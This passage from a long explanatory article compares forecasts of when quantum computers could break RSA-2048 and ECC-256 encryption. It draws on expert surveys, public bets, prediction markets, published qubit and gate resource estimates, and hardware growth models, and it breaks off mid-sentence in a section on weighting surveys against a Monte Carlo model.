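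Mosca and Piani keep the old question so they can compare answers from year to year. That is a good reason not to replace it, but they could add a question about ECC-256 without losing the comparison.

Ivezic also objects that several new estimates of the machine needed for an attack appeared after the 2025 panel had answered. According to Physics World, the lowest figure for RSA-2048 had fallen from a million physical qubits to 100,000 by February 2026, and the design with 10,000 atoms followed. Ivezic concludes that an annual opinion survey cannot keep up, and recommends tracking measurable capabilities with Ivezic's own benchmark.

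However, not all of these results would change an expert's answer. The 10,000-atom machine would be far too slow to meet the survey's 24-hour limit. It matters more for ECC-256, which the panel was not asked about. A capability benchmark also doesn't show how many years it will take to reach the required capability, which the panel at least tries to estimate.

### Have the older forecasts come true?

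Only the five-year forecasts from 2019, 2020 and 2021 are old enough to check. Nobody has publicly broken RSA-2048, and today's machines are so far from being able to do it that a secret success is very unlikely. Five-year forecasts are a weak test because most experts expect little within that time. In 2024, 18 of the 32 experts put the five-year chance below 1%. If no machine capable of breaking RSA-2048 appears by 2029, an expert who said 1% will have a Brier score of 0.0001, and the upper average of 14% will have a score of 0.02. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, but they are little help in judging who is right about 2035. The ten-year forecasts from 2019 can't be fully checked until 2029.

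In the 2024 edition, Mosca and Piani also compared what successive panels expected for the same calendar year. For example, a 2019 forecast for ten years ahead and a 2024 forecast for five years ahead both refer to 2029. They found such pairs broadly consistent, especially among people who had answered every time, and inferred that experts see steady progress. But the forecasts could also agree because respondents remembered their earlier answers and stuck to them.

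The 28–49% in the 2025 edition is a record for a ten-year forecast, but the panels of 2019 to 2021 gave higher odds than the 2025 panel did that a quantum computer able to break encryption would exist by about 2035.

Mosca and Piani caution against reading this as a slowdown. According to Ivezic, they attribute a dip in 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital was scarcer and some research programmes had paused, and they see the 2025 figures as a recovery. Their explanation is plausible, but a change in who answered could also have caused the dip. It also leaves open whether the early panels were too hopeful or the later ones too cautious.

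### Odds from individuals

Individuals can publish new odds soon after a result, without waiting for an annual survey, as Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher and co-author of the paper by Babbush and colleagues, did in 2026. Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032* reports that Drake puts the chance of a quantum computer breaking cryptography in live use at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2032. Drake cited Google's faster attack on elliptic curves, an outside researcher's rediscovery of its main optimisation soon afterwards, and the 10,000-atom design, which Drake had spent a couple of hundred hours studying.

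Drake's odds rise steeply. They imply that if nobody has broken live cryptography by 2030, there is a 44% chance (40/90) that somebody will in the following two years. They are also well above the survey's lower average for 2035, though many of the 26 experts might agree with Drake, since half chose "about 50%" or higher for that date. Drake's forecast adds recent evidence and covers elliptic curves, but it is one person's judgement.

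In 2023, Bernstein had already forecast the same year as Drake for a public break, but with different reasoning. In the slides with that forecast, Bernstein called ignoring advances in algorithms a common mistake. Bernstein had allowed for such advances before they appeared, while Drake reacted to them afterward.

In late April 2026, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction now thought a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible by around 2029". He gave no probability, allowed that they might be too optimistic, and added, "I'm not a timing guy."

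The post is useful because it reports what well-placed people say in private and may not be free to say in a survey. But it is hard to combine with other evidence, because "ought to be possible" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance, and some of the unnamed experts may already be on Mosca and Piani's panel.

Repetition makes this worse, because readers can mistake one opinion for several. Valsorda (2026), a cryptographer who claims no expertise in quantum hardware, relies on what experts say and cites an earlier warning from Aaronson as one reason for urgency. Aaronson, Valsorda and the hardware experts may therefore represent one opinion rather than three independent ones. Skeptical opinions reach the public just as haphazardly. In the comments under the post, Aaronson mentions that the computer scientist Leonid Levin still considers quantum computing a hoax.

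### The bet on 2050

Mattsson complained about the survey and offered to bet $2,050 that no quantum computer would factor the RSA-2048 challenge number, a published test case, before 2050. Bernstein, Mosca, Daniel Apon and the cryptographer John Sahhar accepted. The outcome will be easy to judge because anyone can multiply the two factors and check the result, though a secret break does not count.

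A bet at even odds reveals little about what each side believes. It only shows that Mattsson puts the chance of a break before 2050 below 50% and that the other four put it above. Mosca therefore proposed a more informative version. Somebody who stakes M dollars to win one, on the machine not arriving before some year, expects to profit only if the probability p of its arrival is small enough:

$$pM < 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1}{M+1}$$

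At even odds (M = 1), the threshold is 50%. At 19 to 1 (M = 19), it is 5%, which Mosca considers closer to the risk an organisation might tolerate. Mosca asked Mattsson to name a year for a bet at 19 to 1, but Mattsson closed the even-odds bet without naming one.

The request shows that the original bet is little help in deciding when to migrate. Someone can expect no machine before 2050 and still see a 20% chance of one by 2040, which would be far too high for a hospital with records to protect. Mattsson's optimism rested mainly on two claims, that machines needed a million times more qubits "unless there are drastic improvements in algorithms" and that security agencies would be panicking if they expected a machine before 2050. Mosca objected that the first claim leaves out the chance of those improvements, which is needed to work out the total risk. The estimated number of qubits required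 has fallen sharply since 2023, which supports Mosca's objection.

*New Scientist* left out the caveats when it quoted another participant in the thread, Paul Hoffman, as expecting quantum computers to crack encryption in 2060 "at the very earliest". Hoffman then posted the full statement, which began by saying that Hoffman had no track record in such predictions and that nobody else seemed to either.

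### Forecasting sites

Forecasting sites record predictions and let anyone revise theirs at any time. On Manifold, where users trade with play money, the price of a contract works as a probability. In May 2026, Manifold's *Q-Day before 2030?* stood at 18%. It pays out if a credible public announcement by the end of 2029 shows that a quantum computer can break RSA-2048 or an equivalent elliptic curve. A secret machine would not count, and one trader said the market was about how much governments want to boast. Even so, 18% is well above Drake's 10% by 2030.

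A prediction market's rules can distort its prices. In February 2026, Manifold's *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number?* gave a 32% chance for the years up to 2034 and 26% for 2035–2039. But the market is void if nobody has built a suitable machine by 2100, so these are probabilities on the assumption that one is built by then. For someone who sees a 20% chance that it won't be, the 32% becomes 0.8 × 32%, or about 26%. The market also goes by the date of a peer-reviewed paper, which could come long after the attack. It has only 22 traders, fewer people than Mosca and Piani's panel.

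Metaculus combines users' forecasts without any trading. Its question *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one) …* (2020) concerns the first time such a machine factors any of the published RSA challenge numbers. At the end of 2024, the median forecast from 99 forecasters was May 2039, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2032 to 2053. The estimate has since moved to March 2035, with 136 forecasters, and the site lists the May 2025 million-qubit estimate as a key factor.

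The smallest number in the set, RSA-100, is only 330 bits long, so the event could come before anyone can break RSA-2048. Mosca argued in the pqc-forum thread that the two milestones may not be far apart. Going from 330 bits to 2,048 takes a little over five times the memory and eight times the running time, or about 40 times the resources, and most of the necessary breakthroughs would already have happened. RSA-100 is also a poor public test because an ordinary computer factors it easily, so a dishonest team could look up the answer and pretend that its quantum computer had found it.

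## How large a machine does an attack need, and why does the estimate keep falling?

A resource estimate works out how many qubits and how much time an attack would need on a machine with stated properties, whether or not anyone can build it. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) estimated that a machine of that size could break RSA-2048 in under a week, which helped to move expert opinion that year. Six years earlier, Gidney had co-written an estimate of 20 million qubits. The figure for RSA-2048 has fallen from about a billion physical qubits in 2012 to about 100,000 in February 2026. Much of that fall makes the machine easier to build, but the latest part comes from assuming a different kind of machine, which may be harder to build.

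### From an algorithm to a number of qubits

Researchers first count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates the attack would need if it ran on perfect qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates do most of the arithmetic, but they take extra qubits and time because the usual error-correcting codes don't allow the machine to perform them directly. For each gate, the machine has to prepare a "magic state" in an area set aside as a factory. Gidney's attack uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over about nine runs because each run yields only part of the answer.

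Gidney assumes a square grid of qubits, each interacting only with its neighbours, in which one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. He also assumes that a round of error checks takes a microsecond and that the conventional computer controlling the machine takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement.

These assumptions and the length of the attack determine how much error correction it needs. A run takes about 12 hours, and Gidney allows for 1,600 logical qubits, so the number of chances for a logical error is

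$$1{,}600 \times 12 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^6 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{13}$$

If a logical qubit fails once in 10<sup>15</sup> rounds, about 93% of runs finish without an error. A surface code of distance 25 is good enough for that, and it takes 1,352 physical qubits for each logical one. Most of the logical qubits sit idle at any moment, and a denser form of storage holds those with 430 each. The machine then needs 1,280 idle logical qubits, 131 active ones, and a work area with six factories that takes the space of another 126:

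$$1{,}280 \times 430 + (131 + 126) \times 1{,}352 = 897{,}864$$

Gidney rounds this up to a million, partly in case the dense storage works less well than expected.

The running time depends on how fast the factories produce magic states. Together they supply one every 25 microseconds. The largest additions need 32 magic states, which take 0.8 milliseconds to supply, and Gidney allows 2 milliseconds for the whole operation. All the operations in a run add up to 12.07 hours. The attack needs 9.2 successful runs on average, and about 7% of runs are lost to errors, so it takes 12.07 × 9.2 / 0.933 ≈ 119 hours, or just under five days.

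An attack with more operations has more chances to fail, so it needs a stronger error-correcting code and more physical qubits. Reducing the number of operations may therefore also reduce the size of the machine.

### Trading qubits for time

An attacker with more qubits can finish sooner. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design from the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 94,000 physical qubits for a month, 135,000 for a week or 381,000 for a day. The extra qubits work on separate parts of the calculation at the same time but share one memory, so running roughly thirty times faster needs only about four times as many qubits.

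Algorithms offer a similar choice, between fewer qubits and fewer gates, and the trade is sometimes a very poor one. Babbush and colleagues give two versions of their attack on ECC-256, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other with 1,450 and 70 million. They compare these with an earlier design by Chevignard and colleagues that uses only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Compared with the 1,200-qubit version, that design saves less than a tenth of the logical qubits but needs over a thousand times as many gates, and the extra error correction would also make the physical machine very large.

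Multiplying qubits by days gives a rough measure of total effort. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) describes an attack that takes about 6.7 million qubit-days. Gidney's 2025 design takes about 4.5 million, a reduction of only a third, although it uses 22 times fewer qubits. It was still a large advance, because size is the main obstacle to building the machine, and someone decrypting ten-year-old messages can wait five days. The one-day version of the Pinnacle design uses both fewer qubits and less time, and takes only about 0.4 million qubit-days.

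### RSA-2048 since 2012

Pappalardo and colleagues write that a better algorithm, better error correction or better hardware can reduce the resources an attack needs. In the main series of RSA-2048 estimates from 2012 to 2025, the assumed hardware hardly changed. Gidney's chart of these estimates includes only those with comparable physical assumptions, so the lower estimates describe smaller machines of much the same kind.

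Designs from around 2012 needed about a billion physical qubits. By 2019 Gidney and Ekerå had lowered the estimate to 20 million, and the number of qubits multiplied by the running time was a hundredth of that in comparable earlier estimates. Their design combined improvements from many papers. One, by Ekerå and Johan Håstad, turns factoring into a discrete logarithm problem with an unusually short answer, which takes fewer multiplications. Another uses tables of precomputed values to handle several bits at a time instead of one.

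Improvements in the algorithm and in error correction contributed about equally to the fall from 20 million physical qubits to 0.9 million. The 2019 design used about 6,190 logical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), so Gidney's 1,399 is a reduction by a factor of 4.4. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit, including factories and workspace, fell from about 3,200 to 640, a factor of five.

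The saving in logical qubits came from a 2024 method by Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, which can factor a 2,048-bit number with fewer than 2,048 logical qubits. Many specialists had assumed this was impossible because the machine has to hold numbers of that length while it calculates. The method computes the remainder when a huge product is divided by each of thousands of small primes, one at a time. It then combines the remainders into a running total and keeps only the leading digits, 33 bits in Gidney's version. The total is slightly wrong, but Shor's algorithm still works if the pattern it looks for repeats only approximately. The original method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion.

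The saving in error correction came from storing idle qubits more densely and from cultivation, a newer way to make magic states that takes up less space. Gidney also used fewer magic-state factories, which is one reason the attack takes days instead of hours.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues cut it by about that much by changing one assumption: they allowed qubits to interact with others that are not next to them. This let them replace the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. Their memory stores 16 logical qubits in 1,020 physical ones, or about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 430 in Gidney's densest storage. They kept Gidney's error rate and speed, and adapted his algorithm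 to run in parallel. The first version of the paper contained a technical error in the parallel method, which Marcel Hinsche spotted and helped to correct. The corrected total is still below 100,000 physical qubits.

In October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues reduced the estimate to 22,593 qubits by changing the qubits themselves. Élie Gouzien, one of their co-authors, and Nicolas Sangouard had already published a lower figure in 2021. Their design needed 13,436 qubits and a run of 177 days, and it relied on a separate quantum memory to hold most of the data.

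### ECC-256 and the search for better circuits

An attack on ECC-256 needs about as many logical qubits as one on RSA-2048 but 70 to 90 times fewer Toffoli gates. Until recently, researchers had studied the ECC attack less. In 2023 Daniel Litinski's design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and 9 million physical qubits, on hardware that computes with light. The March 2026 paper by Babbush and colleagues lowered the requirement to below 500,000 physical qubits, assuming the same kind of grid and error rate as Gidney had for RSA. Most of the gain came from a smaller circuit for adding points on the curve. Google withheld the circuit but published a cryptographic proof that it exists.

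Their running time is easy to check. The control computer needs 10 microseconds to react at each Toffoli gate, and the authors add half as much again for overheads:

$$70 \times 10^6 \times 15\ \mu\text{s} \approx 18\ \text{minutes}$$

The version with 90 million gates takes about 23 minutes. Half of the work is the same for every key, so a machine that does this half in advance needs only 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the key.

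In June, Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) presented a circuit that needs roughly the same resources as the hidden one. Gamble and Roetteler (2026), of the ion-trap company IonQ, improved it to get a complete attack with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 70 million.

AI agents now do part of this work. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people and AI agents tried to shrink the point-addition circuit while software checked every entry. The score was the number of qubits times the average number of Toffoli gates, and contestants reduced it to less than half of Google's. A separate entry needed only 813 qubits. The contest used an easier form of the problem, in which one of the two points is an ordinary number known in advance, so Long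 and colleagues had to adapt the circuit before it would work in a full attack.

Agents have also checked the resource counts by writing computer-verified proofs for *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*. The proofs show that attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 succeed with a stated probability, using stated logical resources. Such proofs can rule out mistakes in the logical part of an estimate, but they don't account for noise, so the number of physical qubits still depends on assumptions about hardware.

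Further reductions for ECC-256 seem likely. Babbush and colleagues suspect that circuits for RSA are closer to the best possible than those for ECC, because researchers have studied them longer. Gidney has pointed out on a personal blog that quantum computing is a tiny field, and that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.

The lowest estimate of the physical qubits needed to break ECC-256 combines Google's circuits with much denser error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, mostly by researchers at the company Oratomic, assumes that lasers can move atoms to bring any two together. A memory block can then encode about 30 logical qubits per 100 atoms, compared with well under one per 100 in an ordinary surface code of distance 25.

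The title's figure is for ECC-256, not RSA-2048, and for the slowest version, which would take years to break one key. Breaking an ECC-256 key would take 264 days with 11,961 atoms and about 10 days with 26,000, which the abstract shortens to "a few days". Breaking an RSA-2048 key would take 97 days with 102,000 atoms. The paper calls its estimates for the faster versions preliminary because they assume the machine can perform over a hundred Toffoli gates at once for ECC-256 and over a thousand for RSA-2048.

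### Why the smallest number is not the easiest machine

The table puts the main designs side by side. A round is one cycle of error checks.

| Design | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Round | Special demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 1 μs | none beyond a flat grid |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 94,000 | 1 month | 1 μs | long-range links, fast decoder |
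| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3 days | 1 μs | almost no errors of one kind |
| Oratomic | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 ms | movable atoms, many gates at once |
| Babbush and colleagues | ECC-256 | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 1 μs | none beyond a flat grid |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | ECC-256 | 29,588 | 1 hour | 1 μs | almost no errors of one kind |
| Oratomic | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | 1 ms | movable atoms, many gates at once |

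Judged by qubits alone, the two cat-qubit designs and the atom design for ECC-256 rank far ahead of the grids because they need far fewer. ECC-256 is not necessarily harder to break than RSA-2048 on cat qubits, even though its qubit count is higher. Pappalardo and colleagues fully optimised only the RSA attack and reused its parts for ECC-256, so the ECC-256 count is an upper bound.

A slower quantum computer can need far more qubits to finish an attack in the same time. If a round of error correction took a millisecond, as Oratomic assumes for atoms, the Pinnacle design would need 9.5 million qubits to break RSA-2048 in a month, a hundred times as many as with one-microsecond rounds. One reason is that slower machines need more qubits to produce magic states at the same rate. Babbush and colleagues calculate that breaking ECC-256 in nine minutes uses half a million T states, the simpler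 kind of magic state, every second. At a microsecond per round, 25,000 physical qubits could make them, but at 100 microseconds it would take 2.5 million. Slow machines are therefore likely to be able to read recorded messages well before they can break a key within minutes. Even Oratomic's millisecond is ambitious, since a recent experiment with atoms needed several milliseconds per round.

The number of qubits also doesn't show how hard they are to connect. In the Pinnacle design, each qubit needs links to ten others, in a pattern that does not fit on a flat surface. Babbush and colleagues wrote in March that nobody had yet demonstrated even the seven links per qubit of a less demanding design in superconducting devices. They think half a million qubits on a flat grid would probably be easier to build than 100,000 with such links. Google, where Babbush works, makes flat grids, so this is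 not a neutral judgement. But extra links do make it harder to keep errors low, and more errors would push the number of qubits needed back up.

The program that interprets the error checks, called a decoder, also has to keep up with the hardware throughout the attack. Webster and colleagues simulated their codes with a very accurate decoder and left a fast one to future work. They also tested logical operations only on codes up to distance 10 and extrapolated to the distance of 24 that the attack needs. Their estimate might well hold with a fast decoder and at distance 24, but the surface code has been tested far more.

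Even estimates for flat grids may be too low. Most assume an error rate of 0.1% throughout the machine. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) instead used the range of error rates measured on superconducting hardware. The resources typically needed to break RSA-2048 came out several times higher, and the top of the 90% range was about forty times the bottom. Five different models for estimating these resources differed by only a factor of two, so most of the uncertainty comes from the hardware rather than the choice of model. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, adds that Gidney assumes a grid with no defective qubits, which no manufacturer can guarantee at that size.

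### What a smaller estimate does to the date

A smaller requirement brings the date forward even if hardware improves no faster. The drop by a factor of 22 between 2019 and 2025 equals about four and a half doublings in the size of the machine, which would save more than four years for a company that doubles its number of qubits every year. The saving applies to anyone building a flat grid, because Gidney's lower estimate does not assume better hardware.

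It is harder to tell how much sooner the later reductions make an attack possible. A company that follows the Pinnacle design needs only a tenth as many qubits, but it first has to build the long-range links and the fast decoder. The design brings the date forward only if that work is easier than building ten times as many qubits. Webster and colleagues make a good argument that it could be, because on many kinds of hardware a million qubits would not fit in one device, so engineers would have to connect several anyway. Nobody can say which approach is faster until someone builds a large processor with such links.

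The number of qubits needed also cannot keep falling by factors of ten. Oratomic's smallest machine has about eight physical qubits for each logical one, so better codes could cut the total at most eightfold, and the paper predicts no more than a factor of two. Further reductions would have to come mainly from algorithms that need fewer logical qubits. Running times have more room to fall. The paper suggests that better methods could make its fastest version at least ten times faster.

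A design on paper also leaves most of the engineering undone. When Gidney published the million-qubit estimate, he recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030 but did not say he expected a large enough machine to exist by then. Oratomic's paper likewise lists the parts of its machine that laboratories have demonstrated separately, such as trapping thousands of atoms, replacing lost ones and correcting errors on a few hundred, and says that combining them will take substantial work.

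Advances in algorithms can take effect faster than advances in hardware. A larger processor takes years to build, but a better circuit can run on any suitable existing machine. If a quantum computer is only slightly too small to break ECC-256, a new paper could describe a circuit small enough to run on it.

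## How do models turn machine sizes into years?

A resource estimate gives the size of a machine but not the year in which anyone will build it. For that, a model also needs growth rates. In the simplest version, the best machine has N usable qubits today and that number doubles every d years. Meanwhile, better algorithms and error correction halve the required number, R, every h years. The two numbers meet after t years, when

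$$N \cdot 2^{t/d} = R \cdot 2^{-t/h}, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{\log_2(R/N)}{1/d + 1/h}$$

The models estimate the years remaining by dividing the number of doublings between today's machine and the required size by the number of doublings gained each year. Some models then add a readiness lag, because a company with enough raw qubits may still need years to make them work together as a fault-tolerant machine.

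The table applies this to a machine that starts with 1,000 qubits. The arrival times are illustrations, not forecasts, but the values of d, h and the lag are the two extremes that Gershteyn and Alber allow in their model of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum.

| Progress | Requirement today (R) | d | h | Lag | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000,000 | 1 year | 4 years | 2 years | about 10 years |
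| Slow | 1,000,000 | 2.5 years | 20 years | 12 years | about 34 years |
| Fast | 10,000 | 1 year | 4 years | 2 years | about 5 years |
| Slow | 10,000 | 2.5 years | 20 years | 12 years | about 19 years |

In the first row, the gap is a factor of 1,000, or 9.97 doublings. Dividing by the number of doublings per year, 1/1 + 1/4, gives 8 years, and the 2-year lag brings the total to 10. Making the requirement a hundred times smaller saves 5 years if progress is fast but 15 if it is slow, because each doubling takes longer when progress is slow.

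### Extending past growth

The easiest growth rate to find is the past one. *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing* (Jaques, 2025), an invited talk at the PQCrypto conference, used it to estimate when a machine would reach the 20 million qubits in Gidney and Ekerå's design, assuming no better algorithms. Google's chips had grown from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024, a rise of 45%. At that pace, a machine could break RSA-2048 in 2088. If the number of qubits instead doubles every 18 months, roughly as Moore's law describes for ordinary chips, the date is 2052.

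The 2088 date depends on two data points, and Jaques pointed out that Google had also improved its chips in many other ways in those two years. The talk ended with a warning that RSA was probably easier to break than the estimate of 20 million qubits implied, and a month later Gidney published the estimate of under a million. With the lower estimate, the same two calculations give about 2072 and 2045.

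Steady doubling also means that quantum computers would look harmless for most of the time before they break encryption. On the path where they break RSA-2048 in 2052, Jaques expected them to factor the number 77 in 2032 and to overtake ordinary computers at factoring only in 2049.

A change of design can move the date further than years of steady growth. Jaques calculated that cat qubits would cut the doublings still needed from 18 to 15 and bring the date forward from 2052 to 2047. Denser error-correcting codes, with perhaps 14 physical qubits for each logical one instead of 881, would leave only ten doublings and bring the date to 2039. But these codes need links between distant qubits, and nobody was sure how to compute with qubits encoded this way. Less than a year later, Webster and colleagues published a method for doing so. Their smallest proposed machine has 94,000 qubits, almost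 exactly ten doublings from Google's 105. The long-range links remain unbuilt, so 2039 is not yet a better forecast than 2052. Still, a trend line drawn in 2024 could not have shown that one of the two problems would be solved, at least on paper, by early 2026.

### Counting quality as well as quantity

Qubit counts leave out how often the qubits fail. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined the two in an index they called generalized logical qubits. It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code, and gives a fraction if the machine is too small for even one. For N<sub>P</sub> physical qubits with error rate p, the index is

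$$N_L = N_P \left[ 4\,\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{10}\,p/10^{-18}\right)}{\log\left(10^{-2}/p\right)} + 1 \right]^{-2}$$

Here 10<sup>−18</sup> is the highest error rate allowed for a logical qubit, and 10<sup>−2</sup> is the surface code's threshold. If 0.1% of operations go wrong, the bracket equals 63, so one logical qubit requires 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. At 0.5%, it requires about 47,000.

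Sevilla and Riedel set the requirement for RSA-2048 at 4,100 of these logical qubits and fitted exponential trends to the superconducting machines built by 2020. They found less than 5% confidence that a machine would meet that requirement before 2039. They calculated that figure by refitting the trend to many random resamplings of their data, so it covers uncertainty in the fitted trend but not the possibility that the trend changes. They warned that a careful forecaster's odds could be quite different.

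They also thought the model was biased towards early dates, because it followed only the best reported qubit numbers and error rates, ignored how the qubits were connected, and assumed that exponential growth would continue for decades. But the model also assumed that the requirements for breaking encryption would stay fixed. At an error rate of 0.1%, their 4,100 logical qubits take about 16 million physical ones, while Gidney's design now needs 0.9 million. The 2039 bound is therefore out of date, even if their view of hardware was right.

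Sevilla and Riedel were less than 5% confident that superconducting hardware would reach a proof of concept for fault-tolerant computing before 2026. They defined this as a score of 1 on the index. In 2024 Google made a logical qubit on its Willow chip that had fewer errors than the physical qubits it was made of, which many people would call a proof of concept. But Willow has 105 qubits with an error rate of about 0.3%, so it scores only 0.007. The forecast was right by their definition, but a score of 1 was a poor guide to when error correction would start to work.

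In their data, machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates than smaller machines of the same date. A model that projects the highest qubit counts and the lowest error rates separately therefore combines the best features of different machines, and the result may be harder to build than either trend suggests.

The choice of N illustrates the problem. Gershteyn and Alber start from the 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits of the largest machines they list, IBM's Condor and an array from Atom Computing, both from 2023. The model assumes that the number of qubits doubles at least every 2.5 years, but by this measure it had not doubled once in the two and a half years before the paper appeared. Much of the hardware progress in that time went into the quality of the qubits. Starting from Willow's 105 better qubits would require 3.4 more doublings, which add about 3 years in the fast case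 above and 7.5 in the slow one.

R also depends on qubit quality. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* gives a median requirement 4.6 times the conventional one when it uses error rates measured on large superconducting chips, which are typically about 0.4%, instead of the usual assumption of 0.1%. That is 2.2 more doublings, or a little over three years if the number of qubits doubles every 18 months. The delay is probably shorter, because error rates should improve while the machines grow.

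### Company roadmaps as data

Users of the Quantum Threat Tracker, a program by Cambridge Consultants and the University of Edinburgh, set the growth rate themselves. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) led the project to help British energy companies decide which systems to upgrade first, and explains how the program works in *Proof-of-concept development of a Quantum Threat Tracker (QTT) for the energy sector*.

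The user enters a hardware roadmap, a table of the machines expected in each year with their qubit counts, error rates and speeds. For each type of key, the program adjusts every known attack twice, once to use the fewest qubits and once to run fastest. It then finds the first year in which a machine on the roadmap is large enough to run one of the attacks. A complete circuit for Shor's algorithm is too big for the usual software, so the program counts the operations in one multiplication and scales the result up. It can also calculate the error rate that an attack would require with a given number of qubits.

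NESO's estimate for breaking RSA-2048 with Gidney and Ekerå's method is 16.17 million physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå's own estimate was 20 million, but the program allows more failed runs in exchange for a smaller machine. With the method by Chevignard and colleagues that Gidney later improved, NESO's estimate is 5.75 million qubits and 13 days.

Ivezic's *How You, Too, Can Predict Q-Day (Without the Hype)* reports that the program's demonstration settings give about 2047 for RSA-1024 and 2051 for RSA-2048. These dates come from an example roadmap that users can replace, though some critics think such late dates reassure readers too much. The qubit requirements also need updating. National Grid ESO's *Network Security in a Quantum Future* (2024), an earlier report from the same project, found that qubit counts were doubling about every 18 months. At that pace, replacing the requirement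 of 5.75 million qubits with Gidney's 0.9 million brings the date forward by four years.

National Grid ESO had recommended that the program also handle uncertainty, but NESO lists this as future work, so the first version gives a single year for each attack. Users who enter error rates measured on today's hardware may get no date. The program converts logical qubits into physical ones using Microsoft's Azure Quantum Resource Estimator, which by default accepts codes only up to distance 50. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* reports that this tool and a Google one returned no result for 80–100% of the realistic settings tested.

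The most obvious data for a hardware roadmap are the companies' own published plans. *Brace for impact* (2025) plots plans from IBM, Google, IonQ and others on the same scale as the number of qubits that attacks need, and arrives at a first plausible window of 2027–2033. One plan, from the silicon-chip company Diraq, is for 10 million physical qubits by 2033. Companies know their own engineering better than outsiders, so their plans carry some information. But companies also publish plans to attract investors and customers, and a model that uses a plan as data assumes the company will meet every target on time.

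Even if a company's plan succeeds, the date when encryption breaks remains uncertain. IBM aims for a machine with about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations in 2029, and one with about 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations around 2033. The 2029 machine is too small for any of the attacks described so far. The later one has enough logical qubits for the newer designs by Gidney and by Babbush and colleagues, which need about 1,200 to 1,450. A billion operations should also cover the attack on ECC-256, which takes 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates. RSA-2048 would be close to the limit, because each of Gidney's roughly nine runs takes about 700 million Toffoli gates and many simpler operations.

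Ivezic uses a much stricter test for breaking RSA-2048, which requires about 1,000 logical qubits, a trillion reliable operations and a speed of a million operations per second. The machine IBM plans for 2033 would run only a billion operations, a thousandth of that requirement. Yet Ivezic's own forecast is 2030, give or take two years, and it assumes 100 billion to a trillion operations by then, at least a hundred times IBM's figure for 2033. Either the test is too strict or the forecast is too early, and Gidney's lower gate count suggests that the test is at least part of the problem.

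### Thousands of simulated futures

Nobody knows the right values of d, h and the lag, so Gershteyn and Alber use the Monte Carlo method. A computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the year of arrival and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of arrival by 2040 is the share of runs in which the machine has arrived by then. Their ranges are 1 to 2.5 years for hardware to double, 4 to 20 years for the requirement to halve, and 2 to 12 years for the readiness lag.

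The results centre on about 2052, and the formula gives a rough idea of why. Gershteyn and Alber quote requirements for breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve that run from 0.5 million to about 320 million physical qubits. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 13 million. With that requirement, 1,100 qubits today and the middle of every other range, the wait is

$$\frac{\log_2(13{,}000{,}000/1{,}100)}{1/1.75 + 1/12} + 7 \approx 28 \text{ years}$$

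which ends in about 2054. If the requirement is half a million, as Babbush and colleagues estimate, the same calculation gives 2047. The smaller number deserves more weight. The top of the range comes from a 2022 estimate for an attack lasting an hour, and the newer design is both faster and far smaller. Large requirements are still useful as an allowance for worse hardware than the designers assume, but a forty-fold allowance for error rates would raise half a million only to 20 million.

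In the model, requirements also fall more slowly than they have in the past. Between 2012 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 on a flat grid fell from about a billion to 0.9 million, halving every 1.3 years on average. The model's fastest rate is one halving every four years. A slowdown is reasonable to expect, since the smallest designs have little room left to shrink. But flat-grid designs have more room, so four years looks cautious as a fastest case.

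The expert surveys that Gershteyn and Alber combine with this model centre on 2038–2040, more than a decade earlier. Experts can consider things the model leaves out, such as a switch to denser codes, a large government programme or unpublished results. They also don't have to add a readiness lag to a date that may already include one. But they may trust company roadmaps too readily. The lag is also a weak point of the model, since it is an acknowledged assumption and nobody has measured such a lag.

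To combine the two, Gershteyn and Alber take a weighted average. If the surveys get weight w, the chance of a machine by 2035 is

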